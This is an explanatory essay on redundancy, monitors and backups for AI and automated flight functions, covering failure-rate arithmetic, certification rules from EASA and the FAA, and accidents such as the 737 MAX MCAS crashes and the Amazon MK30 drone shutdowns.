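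A function has integrity if any wrong action it takes is detected, and availability if it can always act when the aircraft needs it. A simple backup provides integrity, because a monitor blocks the dangerous command and the backup replaces it with a safe one. It does not provide availability, because the original task stops. To continue it, the aircraft needs a second component that can do the whole job.

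Improving integrity can reduce availability. Suppose two autopilot channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, and a comparator disconnects both when they disagree. A single faulty channel can no longer steer the aircraft off course, so integrity improves. But a failure in either channel now disconnects the autopilot, which happens about once in 5,000 hours. With a third channel, the two working channels can outvote the faulty one and keep the autopilot running.

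### Automatic landing and the alert height

A fail-passive landing system relies on the go-around as its backup. If the system disconnects during the approach, the crew adds power, climbs away, and either tries again or lands elsewhere. This backup is simple because the crew can climb without seeing the runway. An airliner on final approach sinks at about 3.5 metres per second. If the crew takes two seconds to react and then pulls 1.2 g, the aircraft loses about 10 metres before it stops sinking. Crews who use fail-passive systems in fog therefore have a decision height of at least 50 feet (15 metres), at which they go around if they cannot see enough of the runway.

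Fail-operational systems are for fog so thick that the pilots may see nothing useful before touchdown. If one of the redundant parts fails above the alert height, typically 100 or 200 feet (30 or 60 metres) above the runway, the crew abandons this kind of approach and normally goes around. If it fails below that height, the remaining parts complete the landing.

The alert height works because the rest of the landing is short. An aircraft at 200 feet touches down in less than 20 seconds. Suppose the system has two channels that detect their own failures, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that a particular channel fails in those 20 seconds is about 1 in 1.8 million. The chance that both fail is about 1 in 3 trillion, if their failures are independent.

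The same division applies when an AI is landing the aircraft. A backup that can only climb away is enough high on the approach, but close to the ground the aircraft needs a second function that can finish the landing.

### Emergency landing or continued flight

EASA makes a similar distinction for whole aircraft in its special condition for small vertical take-off and landing (VTOL) aircraft, first issued in 2019. After a critical failure of thrust or lift, a Basic category aircraft must be able to make a controlled emergency landing. The pilot can still choose the direction and area of touchdown, and the design gives the people on board reasonable protection, but the aircraft may be damaged. An Enhanced category aircraft must be capable of continued safe flight and landing, which means reaching its destination or another suitable landing site. EASA requires the Enhanced category for flights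 over congested areas and for commercial passenger transport.

Whether reduced performance is enough depends on what is below the aircraft. A controlled emergency landing protects people when there is an empty field within reach, but an air taxi over a city centre may have only streets and roofs to land on.

An aircraft can keep flying safely without a second copy of everything on board. If an air taxi loses the AI that finds efficient routes through traffic, a conventional autopilot can still fly it to another landing site in a degraded mode. But if the aircraft can find the landing pad only with the AI's camera, it needs a second way to find it. Full redundancy therefore means having a second way to perform every function that the rest of the flight depends on, even if the second way is slower or less efficient.

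### Severity classes and assurance levels

Engineers decide how much protection a function needs based on the effects of its failure. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw explain in *ML meets aerospace* that the safety engineer classifies each failure by severity and sets a maximum probability per flight hour for it. The table shows the usual values for airliners.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate | Assurance level |
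|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion hours | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million hours | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 hours | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

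A wrong command and a missing command can fall into different severity classes. For a passenger aircraft near a hill, an undetected command to descend is catastrophic, while a missing command may be only major if a backup can make the aircraft climb. Just before touchdown in fog, both may be catastrophic.

An assurance level sets how much evidence developers must produce that they have found and removed design errors. It does not give a failure rate. A level A program can still stop working if its only power supply fails, so engineers have to calculate the risk of hardware failure separately.

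According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the ASTM standard requires the monitor, switch and backup that guard a decision component to meet the assurance level of the function itself. If the function requires level A, all three must reach level A. The backup may perform less well than the decision component, for example by flying a slow and wasteful climb, but its developers must still verify it to the required level. Level A work is expensive, which is a strong reason to keep the backup small.

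Bringing the network up to level A is not a realistic alternative. Developers of conventional level A software must show that their tests exercised every decision in the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this coverage measure means little for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

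### How much risk a simple backup leaves

Suppose the AI fails dangerously *a* times per flight hour, and the monitor detects a share *c* of these failures. The backup fails with probability *q* each time it takes over, and the monitor raises *f* false alarms per hour. If every missed failure and every failed takeover ends in a crash, the risk per hour is

a·[(1 − c) + c·q] + f·q.

In this example, the AI fails once in 10,000 hours, a tenth as often as the network in the earlier examples. The monitor detects 99 per cent of these failures and raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails once in 1,000 takeovers.

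| Cause of the crash | Calculation | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses an AI failure | 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Backup fails after a real AI failure | 10⁻⁴ × 0.99 × 10⁻³ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Backup fails after a false alarm | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The aircraft crashes about once in 480,000 hours, compared with once in 10,000 without the backup. Nearly half of the remaining risk comes from false alarms, when the AI is working properly. The formula assumes that the monitor cannot give control back to the AI when the backup fails. If it could do so in time, some of the aircraft lost after false alarms would survive.

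Improving a single part achieves little. If only one of the AI, the backup, the false-alarm rate or the share of missed failures became ten times better, the total crash rate would still be between 1.1 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Improving both detection and the backup tenfold reduces it to 0.2 × 10⁻⁶. To reach about one crash in a billion hours with the same AI and the same rate of false alarms, the monitor would have to detect 99.9995 per cent of failures, and the backup could fail at most once in two million takeovers.

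One crash in 480,000 hours meets the limit for a major failure but is about 2,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. EASA is more lenient with the smallest Basic VTOL aircraft, which carry at most one passenger, but the result is still about 20 times their limit of one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours. It may well be acceptable for a cargo drone such as ALAADy flying over nearly empty country.

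The value of *q* also depends on how long the backup has to fly. If its hardware fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a failure is less than one in a million during a 20-second climb, but 3 in 10,000 during a three-hour diversion across an ocean. A successful test of the climb is therefore weak evidence that the same equipment is reliable enough for the diversion.

By the same figures, real and false alarms together take control from the AI about once in 900 hours. In cruise this usually means a diversion at worst, but in the last 20 seconds of a landing in fog it could mean a crash. The chance of a takeover in those 20 seconds is about 6 in a million per landing, roughly 60 times the limit British regulators set in the 1960s, when their target was no more than one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings. A simple backup would therefore be adequate for those seconds only if nearly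 all takeovers ended harmlessly.

### Why a second copy of the network helps so little

The cheapest second component that can do the whole job is another copy of the same network. If the two copies failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. But if a tenth of each copy's failures also affected the other, shared failures alone would disable the pair once in 100,000 hours, about five times the crash rate with the simple backup. A third copy would not prevent failures that affect all three.

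To match the simple backup, the copies could share only about 2 per cent of their failures. To reach one failure in a billion hours, they could share only one in 100,000 of their failures.

Even a tenth is optimistic for identical networks. If both copies receive the same camera image, they produce the same command, so a flaw from training affects both every time and comparing their commands does not reveal it. Duplication works better for conventional autopilots, because their developers have already verified the software thoroughly. Most of the remaining failures are in hardware, and the two units usually fail at different times.

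Developers could train the second network on different data or give it a different design, but it is hard to establish how much this helps. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

One explanation is that some situations are difficult for every design. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are difficult, that each of two components independently fails in a tenth of these, and that neither fails in any other. Each component then fails once in 1,000 situations. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million situations, but the actual rate is one in 10,000. The risk formula can mislead in the same way, because the value of *q* for real failures must describe how the backup performs in the situations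 where the AI fails, and these may be harder than average.

### A simple backup that may be perfect

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way around this problem in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They consider a complex component paired with a simple one. The simple component is perfect if no design fault would ever make it fail in service. Nobody can be sure that it is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is not.

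Let p_A be the probability that the complex component fails in a given situation, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B.

The argument has three steps:

- Both components can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
- A design fault in the simple component is either there or not, whatever situation the aircraft meets. A difficult situation can make the simple component more likely to fail, but not more likely to be imperfect.
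- The assessor can therefore multiply p_A by p_B, although multiplying the two components' failure rates would be wrong.

The product is an upper limit because even an imperfect component will not fail every time the complex one does. Suppose the AI fails once in 10,000 hours, and the assessor is 99.9 per cent confident that the monitor and the backup are perfect. If only design faults are counted, the AI would then fail without a successful takeover at most once in 10 million hours.

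This limit depends on several assumptions. The assessor may have misunderstood the hazards and so be too optimistic about both components. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that both are certain to fail, which raises the limit to

C + (1 − C)·p_A·p_B.

In the example, a C of one in a million would make the limit about 11 times higher. This treatment of doubt is harsh, because a long series of successful test flights would already rule out components that always fail. Engineers must also add the risk of hardware failures, because perfection concerns only design, and the risk from false alarms, because an imperfect monitor can trigger needless takeovers.

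The 99.9 per cent figure is the hardest to justify because no test can measure it directly. Mathematical proof offers some of the best support and can reveal hidden requirements. Slagel and colleagues analysed a drone that follows another and brakes if it gets too close. Their proof required a limit on the time between the monitor's checks. For drones flying at 10 to 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 2.5 seconds.

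However, the same example shows why a proof should not be trusted completely. With a check every half second, the printed formula puts the threshold 12 metres beyond the minimum distance. The following drone could close 5 metres before the next check and another 12.5 metres while braking, so the margin needs to be 17.5 metres. Either the printed formula contains an error, or the proof uses an assumption missing from the paper.

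Littlewood and Rushby's argument is a reason, besides cost, to keep the backup simple. An assessor can seriously consider whether a few hundred lines of verified code are perfect, but not whether a large neural network is. A second network that can do the whole job improves availability, but this argument can't be used to justify it.

### When a second capable component is worth its cost

An aircraft needs a second capable component when no simple manoeuvre ends safely, such as in the last seconds of a landing in fog or over a city with no landing place within reach.

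The second component should differ from the first in its sensors, its method and preferably its developers. Airliners already use dissimilar designs: the A330's flight controls run on two types of computer, and each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers contains three different processors. If a neural network lands the drone using a camera, the second component could be a conventional landing function that uses satellite navigation and a radar altimeter. Fog that obscures the camera's view would not affect this function, and developers could verify it to level A.

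This is the best arrangement when a conventional function can do the whole job. The AI is then worth including only if it does the job better, for example by landing at sites without precise survey data. But the aircraft cannot rely on the AI at those sites when it needs full redundancy. If only learned components can do the job, two of them may fail in the same difficult situation, and if their outputs differ, the aircraft needs another way to determine which is right.

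Redundancy takes up payload on every flight. Suppose a drone that carries 200 kilograms has a second landing system that weighs 8 kilograms and uses 300 watts. The system takes 4 per cent of the payload, and if the drone's batteries store 200 watt-hours per kilogram, each hour of flight requires another 1.5 kilograms of battery. Verification may cost more than the equipment, because the second system needs its own requirements, tests and evidence, and engineers also have to look for faults it could share with the first.

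The benefit of a second capable component depends on how often the aircraft would use it. At the rates in the example, a fleet of 100 drones, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would have about 220 takeovers a year, of which about 200 would be false alarms. If each takeover forces a diversion, a second capable component could pay for itself. But making false alarms ten times rarer would cut takeovers to about 40 a year without adding weight.

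A second component that activates only when the monitor triggers it also does not help with failures that the monitor misses. In the example, these failures still cause one crash per million hours. The second component helps with them only if the system continually compares that component's output with the AI's and the two do not make the same mistake.

Operators can sometimes remove the need for full redundancy by changing where the aircraft flies. A drone that stays out of fog, lands where it has a clear path for a go-around and crosses towns only within gliding range of open ground can rely on simple backups for more of its flight. These restrictions lead to longer routes and more cancelled flights.

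### What the rules allow in late 2026

EASA gives the most explicit guidance on backups for AI. In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA says applicants have to add protection if they lack enough evidence about the model's training or enough insight into its behaviour. For example, it suggests monitoring the AI's output, disabling the AI when it fails and recovering with a traditional backup system. The more autonomous and critical the AI is, the more likely it is to need this protection, and the safety assessment may require the backup to be independent of the AI. The backup can make up only for gaps in training evidence and explainability, not for a weak safety assessment or poor information security.

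At first, EASA will also not accept any AI component that contains items at assurance level A or B, or allow assurance levels to be reduced for items inside an AI component. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the second restriction to mean that a learned element must fully meet its assigned level even when it is part of a larger system.

Under conventional practice, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can sometimes combine one component at level A with an independent one at level C. If EASA allows this for run time assurance, a learned planner at level C could fly with a level A monitor and backup. If EASA regards it as a forbidden reduction, the planner could not perform that function at all. EASA's wording covers only items inside the AI component, which suggests that the combination is allowed, but a designer would need to settle this with EASA before building the aircraft.

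*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards binding requirements in September 2026. EASA had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. *Christmas Challenge*, 120magl's blog summary of the proposal, lists hazard classes from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact). Automated taxiing, its example of an H3 system, would need rigorous testing and fallback procedures. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

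A pilotless cargo drone with an AI planner falls under EASA's Level 3, advanced automation, in which a human may be remote or absent. Issue 02 does not cover this level, but EASA (2026) added it, along with reinforcement learning, in a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August. For systems that rely on people, EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A designer who names a remote pilot as the backup therefore has to show that the pilot can recognise the failure and recover in time.

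The FAA starts from individual applications instead of a general framework. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early application from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network met existing rules, and the normal assurance requirements were not relaxed. The network is a level D function and the pilot makes the decision, so the case offers no experience with automatic backups. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets no detailed certification rules, so a company with an AI planner and a backup would have to negotiate its own method of compliance. The roadmap favours gaining early experience with lower-risk aircraft, including drones and cargo aircraft.

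Luettig and colleagues describe another approach that the FAA supports, called the Overarching Properties. An applicant must show that the intended behaviour is right, that the system carries it out correctly, and that anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect. A verified backup could support the third claim, because it limits the harm the network's unexpected behaviour can do.

The planned standard ARP6983/ED-324 would give both authorities a common basis, but its publication has been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026, and the target is now December 2026. It stops at level C because the working group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on evaluating the finished product. The draft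 leaves system-level safety assessment largely unchanged, so engineers would presumably judge a conventional backup by existing methods.

The FAA and EASA are trying to bring their approaches closer together. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that their leaders will regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation. Until the two agree on guidance for levels A and B, an aircraft that must complete a level A function after a failure needs enough conventional channels to do so without the AI.

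## Faults that defeat the backup or set it off wrongly

The risk formula measures a backup's weaknesses only by how often it fails when called and how often a false alarm triggers it. Several accidents show how these failures happen. A backup may rely on the same wrong data as the component it replaces, or on a wrong model of the aircraft. It may start too late, or when nothing is wrong, and sometimes nobody manages to stop it. No investigator has traced any of these accidents to a learned component, but the same faults could defeat a backup for an AI pilot.

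### Sharing wrong data with the planner

An uncrewed Pyka Pelican Cargo aircraft clipped a tree with its wing while descending to land and crashed. NTSB Reports (2026), which copies the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the probable cause as an inaccurate obstacle height in the mission planning. After the accident, the operator found a tree, about 15 feet (4.6 metres) taller than its neighbours, that nobody had entered into the planning software.

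A monitor that checked the descent against the same data would have allowed it. The aircraft had no lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the NTSB, such equipment could have detected the tree and aborted the landing. But a separate sensor adds weight and cost, and can give false readings. Flying higher over obstacles is simpler but needs more room. On a 6-degree approach, passing 5 metres higher moves the touchdown point almost 50 metres further along.

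### A wrong weight: the YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from its maker's airport in the California desert. General Atomics built this uncrewed jet for the US Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the aircraft crashed because the autopilot miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. The company corrected the software and resumed flights in May, after a joint review with the Air Force. Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) reports that the type had launched a missile from its internal bay by December.

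Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying, while separate software, the AI pilot, chooses the manoeuvres. A backup that replaced only the AI pilot would still send its commands through the autopilot, so the same autopilot fault could spoil the recovery. Avoiding this requires a second path to the control surfaces, with its own computer and verification.

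Trimble (2026) reports in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvring and had flown only about 43 times. The company's standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but that record is little evidence of how reliable different software is. Even if all 43 flights had been free of crashes, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the crash rate was below about 7 per cent per flight.

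General Atomics has not said in its statements whether the aircraft had a backup for the autopilot, or whether one engaged. The public accounts also omit the size and origin of the error and the aircraft's height when the trouble began. A spokesman said in the company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended" but did not name them. The phrase could refer to something as simple as keeping people away from the runway.

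Trimble calls the design a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. This type of autopilot uses a model of the aircraft to work out which control movements would produce the desired response, so a wrong weight in the model leads to wrong control movements. The aircraft's protective limits are programmed into the same autopilot and could also be wrong if they depend on that weight.

The earlier altitude-floor example shows how a wrong weight would spoil a recovery. Suppose the software assumes a mass m₀, the real mass is m, and the backup calculates the lift for a load factor n. That lift gives the real aircraft a load factor of only n·m₀/m. Stopping a descent at w metres per second then takes

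w²/[2g(n·m₀/m − 1)]

metres of height. With a pull of 1.5 g and a sink rate of 10 metres per second, an aircraft of the assumed weight needs about 10 metres. One that is 10 per cent heavier needs 14, and one that is 25 per cent heavier needs 25. At 50 per cent, the lift only balances the weight, and the descent never stops. A monitor with the same wrong mass would still calculate 10 metres and call the backup too late.

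The backup can detect with an accelerometer that its pull is too weak, and pull harder if the wings have lift to spare. It cannot correct a shallow climb this way, because the climb depends on engine thrust. With 10 per cent more weight, the cargo drone's climb angle falls from 6 degrees to about 5.5, even if drag stays the same. Over 4 kilometres, the drone gains about 380 metres instead of 420, and this loss of about 40 metres is more than the 30 metres of clearance it must keep from terrain.

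If the centre of gravity is not where the backup assumes, the aircraft responds more or less strongly than expected. A conventional aircraft is stable in pitch because its centre of gravity lies ahead of the neutral point, the point where the extra lift acts when the nose rises. If the distance between them is half what the backup assumes, the same elevator movement eventually changes the wings' angle to the airflow by about twice as much. A movement meant to raise the load factor from 1 to 2 g could then raise it towards 3 g.

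Sensors in the landing gear could check both values before take-off. If the nosewheel is 5 metres ahead of the main wheels and carries 10 per cent of the weight, the centre of gravity is half a metre ahead of the main wheels. The sensors add weight and need calibration, and a false reading delays the flight.

The aircraft can also check its mass during the take-off run, while it can still stop. If its expected acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, an extra 10 per cent of mass reduces that to about 2.7. A 1 per cent uphill slope reduces it by another 0.1, so this check can catch only large errors. Alternatively, the monitor can assume the heaviest plausible mass and accept early takeovers, as Whittle did.

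### One faulty sensor: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is conventional software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to make the control column feel heavier near a stall. Like a backup, it compared a sensor reading with a threshold and moved the controls without any action by the pilots, although it was not a backup for another component.

The original version of MCAS used a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020), when that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel,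 but releasing a switch reset the system. Five seconds later it pushed the nose down again by moving the stabiliser another fixed amount, whatever its position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators alone.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the aircraft's sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 more people, for a total of 346.

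The design relied on the crew to back up MCAS, but the Lion Air pilots responded too late. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, in which time MCAS moves the stabiliser by only 0.8 degrees. The Lion Air pilots took longer, partly because they were dealing with several alerts at once, as the crew of Air France 447 had been. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong and inconsistent with Boeing's classification of the failure as major.

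On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had dealt with the same fault by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could do the same, and in November 2018 it ordered pilots to use a revised procedure. One success and one fatal failure were weak evidence for relying on crews again, and the second crash came four months later.

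### The redesign and its costs

Boeing's redesign made MCAS harder to set off by mistake and less harmful when it activates. The FAA's review describes four main changes, each with a drawback.

| Weakness | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | One bad sensor makes MCAS unavailable |
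| MCAS could activate repeatedly | One activation until the angle of attack has fallen again | Less help if the angle stays high |
| Repeated commands could overpower the elevators | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough elevator control | Less authority in extreme situations |
| Some computer faults required a quick response from the pilots | The flight control computers check each other's trim commands and shut down wrong ones | More software to verify, and possible false shutdowns |

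The comparison would have detected the fault in the Lion Air sensor, whose error was almost four times the new limit. It would miss an error of 5 degrees in one sensor, or ice that froze both sensors at the same wrong angle. Turning MCAS off when the sensors disagree is acceptable because the aircraft rarely needs it in normal flight. A cargo drone heading for a hill still needs its backup when its sensors disagree, so it needs a third sensor or a different way to measure the same danger.

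Limiting authority has a clearer drawback in a backup that has to pull up. If the designer capped the pull at 1.3 g instead of 1.5 g to make false activations gentler, stopping a descent of 10 metres per second would take 17 metres instead of 10. The trigger threshold would then have to rise, which would cause more false activations.

An override helps only if the people who need it know how it works. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual, and the trim switches interrupted it only briefly. The cutout switches disabled it completely, but the pilots first had to recognise the problem. A safer override keeps the function off until someone deliberately restores it.

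However, people can cancel a recovery they need, as the B-1B crew did in Texas. On a pilotless aircraft, an override requires a radio link and a remote pilot with enough time to act. The override gives an intruder another way to disable the backup.

The FAA also had more than 40 staff working full time on its review, which lasted over 22 months and took more than 60,000 hours of work. The review included about 50 hours of the FAA's own flight and simulator tests, and analysis of more than 4,000 hours of testing by Boeing.

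### Motors that stopped in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones shut down their motors in flight at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground and the second, four minutes later, at 183 feet (56 metres). According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based partly on NTSB documents, faulty lidar readings had indicated that the drones had already landed. The software then stopped the propellers, as it should after a landing.

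The NTSB gave the probable cause of the accident as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to error in rain, and that the drones were flying in light rain. But the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. This makes the role of rain doubtful, though the false altitude and the software update are well supported.

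The older MK27 had a cross-check that the MK30 lacked: two squat switches, metal prongs that were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing only if at least two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected one. If that account is right, a false lidar reading would not have confirmed a landing while both switches were working. Amazon called the report misleading and objected to the assumption that a different system would have prevented the crashes. It said that it had found other ways to do what the switches did, and that the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that a single wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that the FAA approved a test plan covering the updated altitude sensing in March 2025.

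A second lidar with the same software might not have helped, since the two drones had separate sensors and both failed within minutes. A cross-check needs a different kind of measurement, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. A satellite height that is wrong by 10 metres is useless for detecting touchdown, but it is accurate enough to prevent a shutdown at 66 metres.

An accelerometer could provide another check at little extra weight. Before stopping the motors, the software could reduce their thrust by a fifth for half a second. The accelerometer would then read about 0.8 g in the air but still 1 g on the ground. A hovering drone would lose only about 25 centimetres of height during the test. The main drawback is that a wrong result after a real landing could leave the propellers spinning near people.

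Preventing a mistaken motor shutdown is much easier than recovering from one, because a backup that restarted the motors would have to act very quickly. Suppose the drone stays upright, air resistance is negligible and the motors can lift 1.5 times its weight. If the drone falls for t seconds before the motors return to full thrust, it drops about 14.7t² metres in total before stopping. From a height of 66 metres, it would hit the ground in 3.7 seconds, and the motors would have to be back at full thrust within 2.1 seconds to prevent that.

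In October 2025, an MK30 delivery drone hit a crane boom in Arizona, and a second one struck the same crane while the drones' operator was still investigating the first impact. An operator could reduce this risk by automatically keeping other drones away from a place where one has unexpectedly disappeared, but this would also interrupt deliveries when a drone had only lost radio contact.

### Testing with deliberate faults

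Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to find out whether the backup works. Amazon describes tests in which software stops one of the MK30's motors or disables its main flight computer at different points in a flight. The drone then has to return safely, using a backup computer if the main one is disabled. The company also looks for single points of failure, such as one power source that supplies both a component and its backup. By early 2025 it had flown 5,166 test flights, totalling 908 hours.

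Tests that only disable parts would miss faults like the one in the December drones, whose lidars were working but supplied wrong values. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA calls such data "valid erroneous". A bent or badly calibrated sensor can send a wrong angle that the aircraft's computers still mark as valid. Tests therefore have to include believable false readings and let the fault continue after the first response. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing had not examined repeated wrong activations of MCAS, which were what made the fault so dangerous.

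Another MK30 crashed in February 2025 during a test of its backup landing, which Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the team placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended away from it and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then climbed again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The operator reported no mechanical failure, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to stay clear of an obstacle. The report does not explain the second climb.

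The backup avoided one hazard by flying into another, and then did not stay in its end state. The test caused substantial damage but no injuries. The same failure in a customer's garden could have hurt someone. In November 2025 the backup landing worked after an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas.

The February crash also shows why testing one fault or hazard at a time is not enough. With 20 possible faults and hazards and five phases of flight, testing each one alone takes 100 tests, and testing every pair takes 950. Most of these tests can run in a simulator, which costs less but reproduces only the behaviour that engineers have modelled. The combinations where the aircraft's response is hardest to predict still require real flights over empty ground, and the test budget has to allow for losing some aircraft.
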